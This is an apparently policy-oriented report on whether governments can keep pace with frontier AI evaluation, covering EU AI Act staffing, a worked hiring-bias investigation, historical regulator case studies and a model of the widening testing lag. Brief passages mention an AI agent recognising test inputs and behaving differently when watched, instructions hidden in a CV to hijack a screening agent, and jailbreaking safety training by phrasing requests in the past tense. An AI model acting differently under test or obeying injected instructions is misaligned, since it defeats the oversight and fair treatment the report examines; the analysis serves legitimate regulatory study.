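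If 60 experts each gave the AI Office ten days a year, they would together do the work of fewer than three full-time employees. They may be more useful for deciding what to test and judging whether a result is credible than for running hundreds of long tests.

For testing, the Commission can create a standing list of outside evaluators and choose from it as needed. This would avoid a new tender for each model, which could easily take longer than the model stays at the frontier. The Commission can also award contracts through normal EU procurement.

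Evaluators who are both skilled and independent are hard to find. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A security firm that has just tested a model for OpenAI knows a lot about frontier models but has this kind of connection. The regulation does not automatically exclude such a firm, but the developer under examination can object to the appointment. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff, so the Commission may have to choose between an experienced firm with commercial ties and an independent one that elicits less of the model's capability.

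### National authorities

National authorities remain responsible for many of the systems that companies build on general-purpose models. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give these authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. Their permanent staff must collectively have an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This count may miss countries that had chosen an authority but not yet notified the Commission, and it doesn't show how many people each authority employs. However, an authority can't recruit AI specialists until it has been legally established.

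In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed moving more supervision to the AI Office, partly because member states had trouble finding specialists. Centralising the work avoids 27 separate searches for the same scarce people, but it also makes more of the Act's enforcement depend on an office that is itself short of staff.

National authorities will supervise AI in policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions even when the AI Office would otherwise be responsible, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. They also supervise most systems that one company builds on another company's model.

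### A complaint about a hiring system

Suppose a woman applies for a job as an accountant in January 2028, and the employer's software ranks her application near the bottom. She suspects the software marks down women and complains to the market surveillance authority. By then, the rules on high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, will have applied for a month.

The national authority first has to work out whether it is responsible for the case. It is responsible if a small company built the hiring tool on a model from OpenAI. The case goes to the AI Office if OpenAI built both the model and the tool, or if the tool is part of a very large online platform. A lawyer can usually settle this from the contracts and the product description.

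Next, the authority checks whether the tool counts as high-risk. The supplier might argue that the tool only sorts files and does not influence who gets an interview. If so, the Act requires the supplier to document its reasons and hand them over on request. Investigators can compare those reasons with the supplier's advertising and with how the employer uses the rankings.

If the tool is high-risk, the supplier must have technical documentation that shows how it complies. The authority can ask which data the supplier used, how it tested for bias and what a human recruiter is supposed to check. Some employers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the authority. The case might end here, because investigators don't need to run the model to find a breach if the supplier never tested for bias or the employer ignored the instructions.

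If the documents look satisfactory, the authority can test the product. It might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's first name. Suppose the tool shortlists both or neither in 940 pairs and only one in the other 60, choosing the man in 45 and the woman in 15. Without a preference, the expected split would be 30 to 30. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is

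z = (45 − 30) / √(60 × ½ × ½) = 3.9

A tool that treated the names alike would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, only about once in 7,000 tests, so the result is strong evidence that this tool treats them differently. The authority needs a statistician, a way to submit applications in bulk and someone who knows recruitment, but it doesn't need anyone who can draw out a frontier model's full capabilities.

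This test also stays useful much longer than a cyber range. Hacking tests become too easy as models improve, but a more capable model does not by itself make a hiring tool fair. The authority can rerun the same pairs after an update, changing the names and job histories if it suspects the supplier has tuned the tool to pass.

The authority would need skills in evaluating frontier AI if the product were an agent that read applications, searched the internet for information about candidates and interviewed them. The agent's decisions might change from one run to the next, so investigators would have to repeat each comparison. It might detect that two nearly identical applications were a test and behave more carefully. An applicant might also hide instructions to the model in a CV, and testing whether the agent follows them takes experience of attacking models. An authority without staff who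 have these skills would need help from the AI Office, whose recruitment notice mentions joint investigations with member states.

The cause of the bias also affects who can fix it. If the supplier's instructions cause it, the authority can order the supplier to change them. If the underlying model causes it, dozens of products in several countries may have the same fault. The AI Office is then better placed to examine the model once than 27 authorities are to examine each product. For most breaches, including this one, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

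If the woman had complained in 2026, she could not have relied on the high-risk rules, but some narrower rules already applied. For example, a chatbot that interviewed her after 2 August would have had to tell her it was not a person.

### What the postponement gives authorities time to do

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and member states reached agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

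The Commission justified the delay by saying that member states had not done enough to implement the Act and that companies needed more time to adapt to it (Euronews, 2025). A critic of the proposals warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model and never know it.

Governments can use the time to name the remaining authorities, give them legal powers and hire staff. They also need to designate the private bodies that will certify some high-risk products before sale. Technical standards have to be ready too, because without them a supplier and an investigator may disagree about what counts as an adequate bias test. The AI Office has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. In November national representatives on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, compared their experiences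 of market surveillance.

An authority could also practice by testing several hiring tools in 2027, with the suppliers' agreement, before any complaint arrives. It could share its test applications with other authorities. A government that hasn't named an authority by the start of 2027 will have 11 months for all of this. If it hires as slowly as the AI Office, most of that time will pass before its first specialist arrives.

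The AI Office has to enforce the rules on frontier models now, because the postponement does not affect them. The postponement does give the office more time to hire before complaints about high-risk systems arrive. But most of its new recruits will start during 2027, and in December of that year the same two units will also become responsible for many high-risk products.

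## How earlier technical regulators caught up, or did not

Other regulators have run short of specialists, and some recovered quickly. In 1992 Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies for reviews, and the agency cleared its overdue applications in under three years. After the market crash of May 2010, US securities regulators proposed a new database of trades, but brokers did not start reporting to it until June 2020.

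The regulation of drugs, share trading, cars, aircraft and diesel emissions provides five well-documented cases. For each, it helps to know what the regulator failed to keep up with, how it found out, how long it took to gain the missing skill and who supplied that skill.

### Drug reviews and the 1992 user fees

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Between 1980 and 1992 a review took about two and a half years on average. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained about the delay, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (2002). The FDA could see the problem without an inquiry by counting its overdue applications. It knew how to review drugs but had too few reviewers.

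The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required companies to pay a fee with most applications, plus annual fees for factories and products. The FDA spent the money on drug reviews and promised to finish a set share of those reviews by a deadline. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an overview for emergency physicians.

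On 1 October 1992 the FDA had 695 overdue submissions. Only 34 were applications for new drugs, and more than 80% were requests to change how a company made an existing product. The FDA told Congress that it had cleared the whole backlog by July 1995. Companies withdrew 157 of the submissions, many of them long inactive, so the FDA did not have to decide on those. But it also got faster at reviewing applications for new products, completing 93% of those submitted in fiscal year 1994 within a year, compared with 42% before the law.

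GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, put the FDA's review staff at 1,277 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 1992 and 2,346 in 2000. At that rate, the staff would double in about nine years, compared with 13 months for AISI's technical staff. This was fast enough because the workload hardly grew. Companies submitted 96 applications for new products in 1993, 126 in 1995 and about 100 in 2001. Reviewers could also judge the products by established kinds of clinical trial.

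Even this growth required the FDA to recruit 1,023 people by the end of fiscal year 1995 to gain 399, because so many others left. An AI institute with similar turnover would have to hire about 256 evaluators to add 100. GAO found that 14.1% of the FDA's mathematical statisticians left each year from 1998 to 2000, compared with less than 4% at two other federal health agencies. FDA officials blamed higher salaries in industry. The agency gave about 250 reviewers extra pay of up to 10% of their salaries to persuade them to stay.

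The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For priority drugs, which promise a significant benefit over existing treatments, it fell from 21 months to six. These figures probably exaggerate the law's effect. GAO grouped drugs by year of approval, so the 1993 medians include old applications from the backlog. Approval times were also falling before the law, from a median of 29 months in 1987 to 21 in 1991.

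Researchers disagree about how much the fees themselves mattered. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which every 100 additional staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, whoever paid for them. Another study found that the fee system cut review times by 34% on top of the effect of extra resources. If the first study is right, a government could get most of the benefit by paying for more reviewers from taxes, but if the second is right, it also needs the deadlines or some other incentive. The evidence is thin, as Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what besides clinical evidence affects approvals, and two research programmes produced more than half of them.

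### What the fees cost the rest of the agency

The FDA had slightly fewer staff in 2000 than in 1992. It gained 1,069 drug reviewers and lost 1,165 people elsewhere, including some who worked on food safety and medical devices. The law let the agency collect fees only if it kept up its own spending on drug reviews, and Congress did not fully fund the agency's pay rises. The FDA covered the shortfall by cutting other work, such as inspections of device manufacturers.

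The same rule was still a problem in 2025, when Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that the agency might have to cut other programmes to keep its fees. The fees also did not prevent the government from cutting about 3,500 FDA positions that April, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*.

Congress also has to renew the system every five years. The present authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. In August 2026 the agency published its proposed performance goals for 2028 to 2032 (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA develops these goals in talks that include the drug industry, so the companies it reviews help set its targets.

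### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

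Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that reviewers under time pressure spent too little time on the last stages of a review, such as writing the label and planning how to manage risks.

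Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety* and disagreed. They reported data errors and omitted variables that could explain the result, and once both were corrected, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but serious safety problems are so rare that a few errors could make a real difference. Carpenter had already had to correct an earlier version of the finding, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. After that correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11).

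The total number of withdrawals is no more conclusive. The FDA withdrew six of the 193 new drugs it approved from 1985 to 1992 and nine of the 259 it approved from 1993 to 2000. One fewer withdrawal in the second period would have made the rates almost equal.

There is better evidence that the deadlines encouraged the FDA to postpone difficult decisions. The agency can meet a deadline by sending the company a letter that lists unresolved problems, which starts another round of review. Between 1998 and 2001, the share of standard applications it approved in the first round fell from 54% to 37%. An AI institute that had to report within two weeks of a model's release could likewise meet its deadline by running only the quickest tests. A speed target therefore needs a minimum standard for the tests, such as a token budget.

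Even so, the FDA was still meeting most of its review goals twenty years after the law passed, according to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2012).

### The flash crash and two databases

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Computers were doing much of the trading, too fast for regulators' tools to follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, learned of the problem when everyone else did.

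The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* 12 days after the crash. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the data behind it covered trades in more than 19 billion shares and quotes for over 7,800 securities, for every millisecond of the day. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), who chaired the two commissions, released the full explanation on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash.

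The final report blamed a combination of events rather than a single culprit, as Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, summarised in *Crash Cart*. Traders were already nervous about Europe and buyers were becoming scarce when one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Other traders then spread the shock from one market to the next.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He had placed such orders on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

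To see trading more clearly, the SEC bought a system called MIDAS from Tradeworx, a firm that had built the technology for its own high-speed trading. MIDAS collects the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, about a billion records a day, with times accurate to a microsecond. The SEC began using it in January 2013, less than three years after the crash, and paid about $2.5 million for the first year. MIDAS shows every public order but does not identify who placed it.

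The SEC wanted the Consolidated Audit Trail to fill that gap by following each order from the customer through the broker to the exchange. It proposed the database in May 2010 and adopted the rule in July 2012. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body then had to write a joint plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They hired Thesys, a company from the same group as Tradeworx, to build the database, but replaced it in 2019 after delays. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, and the system was not complete until 2024.

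MIDAS used data that was already for sale and needed only a contract between the SEC and one firm. The audit trail required competing exchanges to agree on a design and thousands of firms to change their record-keeping, and those involved argued about who would pay and how to protect customers' details. The supplier's skill cannot explain the difference, since related companies worked on both projects. The EU's AI Office could face similar delays if it asked all developers to report their internal tests in a common format. A public body can start using commercial software or a released model much sooner.

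### Toyota's electronic throttles

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls the air going into the engine. Toyota began replacing the cable with sensors, a computer and a small motor in the late 1990s. Over the next decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received more and more complaints that Toyotas had sped up by themselves.

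The agency had investigated complaints of unintended acceleration before. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that in the 1980s the agency received 556 such complaints for every 100,000 Audi 5000s, against an average of 28 for all vehicles. It asked engineers at a federal transport research centre to investigate, and they could find no combination of faults that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at once without leaving physical evidence. They concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, perhaps because the Audi's layout was unfamiliar.

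A broader 1989 study by the same centre reached a similar conclusion. The centre's engineers had tested cruise-control units for months under electromagnetic interference and changes in temperature and power supply. By the 1990s car makers had changed their designs so much that those results no longer applied, but NHTSA's investigators continued to sort complaints by the study's description of a typical pedal mistake.

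Sorting complaints this way saved time, and many drivers probably had pressed the wrong pedal. But a software fault may leave no physical evidence, so investigators can't rule one out just because they find no broken part. NHTSA had few people who could examine the software.

In 2010, after fatal crashes involving Toyotas and hearings in Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration borrowed engineers from NASA. The study took ten months, according to Work Truck (2011). The engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation, the U.S. Department of Transportation reported. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents. By then, Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for mechanical problems: pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped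 them.

The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyotas, "Period." IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* notes that NASA had concluded only that it had not found one. NASA's engineers had warned that the system was too complex for them to prove that it could never cause unintended acceleration. Similarly, when an AI model fails a dangerous task, evaluators can't conclude from that failure that it could never succeed.

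Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it reached its conclusions. In 2013 a software expert testified for the victims of a Toyota crash in Oklahoma. He said the source code, which his team had studied for longer than NASA had, contained faults that could cause a loss of throttle control. The jury found Toyota liable. Neither the ten months of expert work nor the verdict settled the engineering question.

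### Delegation to Boeing

A regulator may never acquire some critical skills. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office with about 45 staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

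The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. The information was scattered across documents that Boeing had not fully updated as the design changed.

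Boeing had some warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. He described the result as catastrophic. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had.

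About 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review that followed, and the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again after 20 months. So the agency could find the necessary expertise once it did the work itself. It had gone without that expertise during the original five-year certification because it relied on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf.

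AI developers also do most of the testing of their own models. Governments could reasonably keep relying on some of it, because no public body has enough evaluators to repeat every test. But AI models also change between tests, and the Boeing case shows the need for public evaluators who can recognise when an old result no longer applies.

### Volkswagen's software and the road tests

American regulators used to test a diesel car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that recognised this test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully turned on the emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. (AISI is studying whether AI models do the same.)

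The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to be clean. It paid West Virginia University well under $100,000 to confirm this on the road, partly to persuade European regulators that clean diesels were possible. A small team put portable instruments in three cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

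The team published its results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December, but the regulator found that their emissions were still too high. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the team's report and about seven years after the first cars went on sale.

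West Virginia University had its skills partly because regulators had caught an earlier deception. In 1998 the EPA settled with makers of truck engines that also ran cleaner in tests than on the road, and the university's engineers developed portable measuring equipment as part of the work that followed. Regulators could therefore call on a skill they had helped create but had not kept in their own offices.

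Europe had similar measurements earlier but did less with them. Scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published road tests in 2011 in which diesel cars exceeded emission limits several times over. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the authorities had known for years that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but that none had looked for software that recognised the test. National authorities approved the cars, and the Commission had no power of its own to withdraw an approval.

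### Why some gains came quickly

| Case | What outran the regulator | How it found out | Time to gain the skill or data | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug reviews (FDA) | The number of applications | Its own records and complaints | Under 3 years to clear the backlog | New staff, paid partly from company fees |
| Flash crash (SEC and CFTC) | Automated trading | A crash in public view | 5 months to explain it; under 3 years for MIDAS; 10 years for brokers' first audit-trail reports | A trading firm, then exchanges and brokers |
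| Toyota (NHTSA) | Electronic throttles | Drivers' complaints and fatal crashes | 10 months for the study, about a decade after Toyota introduced the technology | NASA |
| 737 MAX (FAA) | Flight software that Boeing had changed | Two crashes | 20 months after the grounding | FAA staff, with foreign regulators and NASA |
| Volkswagen (EPA and California) | Software that recognised the official test | A university's road tests | 16 months from the results to the admission, about 7 years after sales began | A university team, then California's regulator |

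Borrowed experts produced results fastest, because NASA and West Virginia University already employed people with the right skills. A government could send specialists from its intelligence agencies or universities to an AI institute for a few months. This works best when the question is narrow, such as whether a particular throttle has a fault. NHTSA's experience with the 1989 study suggests that after the experts leave, an agency may keep using their methods even when the technology has changed.

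Fees can pay for permanent staff. User fees covered 7% of the FDA's spending on drug reviews in 1993 and nearly half in 2001. Suppose fees also covered half of the $84 million a year that IFP estimated an "equipped" CAISI would need, and developers submitted 20 model versions a year. The fee would be $2.1 million per submission, slightly less than the fee for a drug application in 2016. The leading AI companies could easily afford this.

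Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a drug without its approval. An AI company that disliked the fee or the testing could withdraw from its voluntary agreement with CAISI. To collect fees reliably, a government would have to make testing compulsory or charge all large developers, whether or not they submitted a model. It would also have to protect the rest of the agency's budget. If CAISI could spend the fees only on testing American companies' models, its assessments of Chinese models might shrink, as the FDA's device inspections did.

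The power to withhold approval also made companies cooperate. Volkswagen gave technical excuses for more than a year, then admitted the truth within months of learning that it might not be able to sell its next diesels. Boeing could not deliver any MAX to American airlines until the FAA was satisfied. Neither AISI nor CAISI has this power, and the European Commission has a similar one but has not yet used it.

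Regulators moved faster when they could get the evidence without the industry's agreement. The West Virginia team needed only cars that anyone could rent or borrow, and MIDAS used data that the exchanges already sold. NASA, by contrast, needed Toyota's source code, and the audit trail depended on thousands of firms. Regulators can download open-weight AI models themselves, but they still depend on the developer for full access to a closed model.

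Regulators did most of their fast work after a crisis, too late for the people who died in the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had an estimate of the danger three months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash and did not ground the aircraft. The FDA sped up drug reviews without a disaster because patients and companies both pressed it to. Users of AI systems are less likely to demand more testing, because it may delay the products they want.

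### How far the comparison holds

Five cases are too few to separate these causes. The FDA received money, staff and deadlines together, and researchers still disagree about which mattered most. In the Volkswagen case, regulators had both good measurements and the power to refuse approval, so nobody can tell what they could have achieved with the measurements alone.

These cases are also famous, mostly because something went badly wrong. Regulators that kept up attracted less attention, so the sample probably contains too many dramatic failures and too few routine successes. It also excludes deceptions that nobody has discovered, so we don't know how long undetected problems last. Most of the cases are American, and American agencies can draw on institutions such as NASA that few other countries have.

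AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows more than fourfold in ten months, the length of NASA's study, and about 130-fold in the 33 months the FDA took to clear its backlog. The FDA could catch up by hiring because drug applications changed little between 1992 and 1995. An AI institute that hired at the same rate would be training new staff on tests that the latest models had already passed.

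The other regulators mostly knew what they wanted to measure. For example, the law limits the nitrogen oxides a car can emit per mile, and an engineer with the right instrument can check them. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, and they disagree about how many tokens or attempts a fair test needs. Their position is most like that of the NASA engineers who had Toyota's code, enough money and ten months, but still could not prove the software was safe.

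## Whether public evaluation must always lag

A developer will nearly always learn what its model can do before a government does, but that alone does not make the gap long or mean that it must grow. The argument that public evaluators must fall further behind depends on several premises, each of which can be at least partly rebutted.

### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, wrote that emerging technologies were accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems have outdated rules and others have no meaningful rules. Larry Downes had said in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally, as Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem,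 the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) recounts.

The Collingridge dilemma, which dates from 1980, is that governments can change a technology's course early on but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, changing course is difficult because so many people and institutions depend on the technology. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies both ideas to frontier AI.

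*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 his company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them, so it asked for laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures. It called for binding limits only in 2026. He now worries that governments' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

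Marchant and Downes were writing about law, which moves more slowly than testing. AISI can write a new test without asking Parliament. Some legal delay is also deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that regulators often wait because a new technology may fail, or because early rules may turn out too strict or too lax. These are poor reasons to delay measurement, since testing a model doesn't commit a government to anything. The evidence dilemma is an argument for testing sooner, because better evidence makes the choice less risky.

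### The argument that the lag is permanent

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers see a model before anyone else does.
2. People learn elicitation mainly by building models.
3. Governments pay too little and buy too slowly to get those people and their tools.
4. Nobody can write a test for a capability that nobody has imagined.

Bengio and colleagues support most of this. They report that leading companies use internal systems more capable than the public ones, that some public institutions struggle to build technical capacity, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure. IFP adds that competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about frontier models. It also notes that finding the limits of a model's abilities takes experiments with many different set-ups, which developers do as part of their daily work.

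None of these writers defends the whole argument. Marchant wanted new legal tools. IFP believes its $84 million version of the American centre, about the price of one F-35A fighter, could keep the government properly informed.

There is good evidence that testers miss problems they have not thought to look for. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. To catch this before release, a tester would have had to suspect that a warmer tone affects accuracy.

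But developers can't test for what they haven't imagined either. This limit is a serious safety problem, but it delays everyone and is no reason for governments to be later than companies.

If public evaluators always get each model three months after its developer does, they stay three months behind rather than falling further behind. The lag grows only if public capacity grows more slowly than AI capabilities, and the premise about pay and procurement is the main reason to expect that.

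### A formula for the lag

Suppose the length of task the best models can complete doubles every C months, and the length a public body can test properly doubles every P months. At the start, the public body can measure what the best models could do L0 months earlier.

In t months the public body's reach grows by t/P doublings. AI developers needed C months for each of those doublings, so the public body has covered t × C/P months of AI progress while t months went by. Its lag is now

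L(t) = L0 + t(1 − C/P)

If C is 4.7 and P is 12, the public body covers 0.39 months of progress each month, and its lag grows by about 7.3 months a year.

| C (months) | P (months) | Change in lag per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7 | No growth in capacity | +12 months |
| 4.7 | 22, the growth of the AI Office's total staff | +9.4 months |
| 4.7 | 13, the growth of AISI's technical staff | +7.7 months |
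| 4.7 | 12 | +7.3 months |
| 4.7 | 4.7 | None |
| 4.7 | 4 | −2.1 months |
| 3 | 12 | +9 months |

AISI published its report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. Almost two years later, it published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra about 14 days after OpenAI issued the system card. If AISI's capacity had grown only as fast as its staff, its lag should have grown by about 15 months between the two reports.

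Publication delay is a poor test of the formula, though, because an institute that is falling behind can still publish on time by running tests that are too easy or stopping them too early. Its lag then shows up as a weak result. AISI's hacking suite had nearly run out of hard tasks by May 2026, and tests run at its standard token limit understated the best models' abilities by about 13 months of progress. That figure is near the formula's 15 months, but the match is probably a coincidence, since AISI could close much of the gap by spending an average of about $10 on each run.

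Headcount is also a bad measure of testing capacity. An institute that copies the software AISI built over two years saves much of that time at once, and a formula with a steady growth rate can't represent the resulting jump in capacity.

Productivity can make up for slow hiring. If staff numbers double every S months and the output of each evaluator doubles every Q months, then

1/P = 1/S + 1/Q

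If S is 13, AISI would keep up with a 4.7-month doubling time if each evaluator's output doubled every 7.4 months. Better models can provide part of that increase, and a larger part as AI speeds up. The lag would stop growing if evaluators became 56% more productive each time the length of tasks that models can complete doubled. Models probably can't raise productivity that much across the whole job while they are still poor at designing tests.

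The formula also assumes that doubling the length of the tasks in a test doubles the work. If it multiplied the work by only 1.4, the lag in the 12-month case would grow by 2.3 months a year instead of 7.3. The work of running the test may well grow this slowly, but the work of timing human experts on it does not.

So the formula should not be used to forecast AISI's delays. It is more reliable for an institute that builds a cyber evaluation suite once and never updates it, because such an institute falls another year behind every year.

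### Holding a release until testing ends

A government cannot see a model before its developer does, but it can delay the model's public release until testing is finished. Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. The tester could be a government agency or a private firm that the government authorises and inspects.

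The United States tried something similar in 2026 without a new law. On 2 June President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered". The voluntary access period for these models lasts up to 30 days and comes before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

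Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which cut off public access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July. The two holds lasted 18 and 12 days. In the cases with known dates, AISI's first reports in 2026 took about two weeks or less, so 18 days would be enough for a first report if the evaluators had the model from the start, but not for full red-teaming or an uplift study.

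A hold keeps a better model from users for as long as it lasts. If every release came 30 days later, the best model available to the public would handle tasks about 14% shorter than it would without the delay, but it would improve at the same rate. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often testing finds something serious. Suppose a month's delay costs society $1 billion and a dangerous flaw would cause $100 billion of damage. The hold is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the flaw exists, the tests reveal it and someone fixes it in time.

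Rivals are a bigger difficulty. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow itself down but not its rivals, and that the same is true of countries. Investors also expect speed, and the paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors, and reports OpenAI's view that such government access should not become permanent.

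In July 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. Holding a new closed model back from release for 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, counted from release. It would not slow the developer's research, because the company could keep training its next model while the government tested the current one. A short hold is therefore much easier to defend than a long one. Rivals have also agreed to checks before. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors.

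A government that can delay models can also use that power to reward and punish. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an administration could use approval to extract concessions from companies or restrict speech. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility that a president could give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice, so this worry exists on both sides of American politics.

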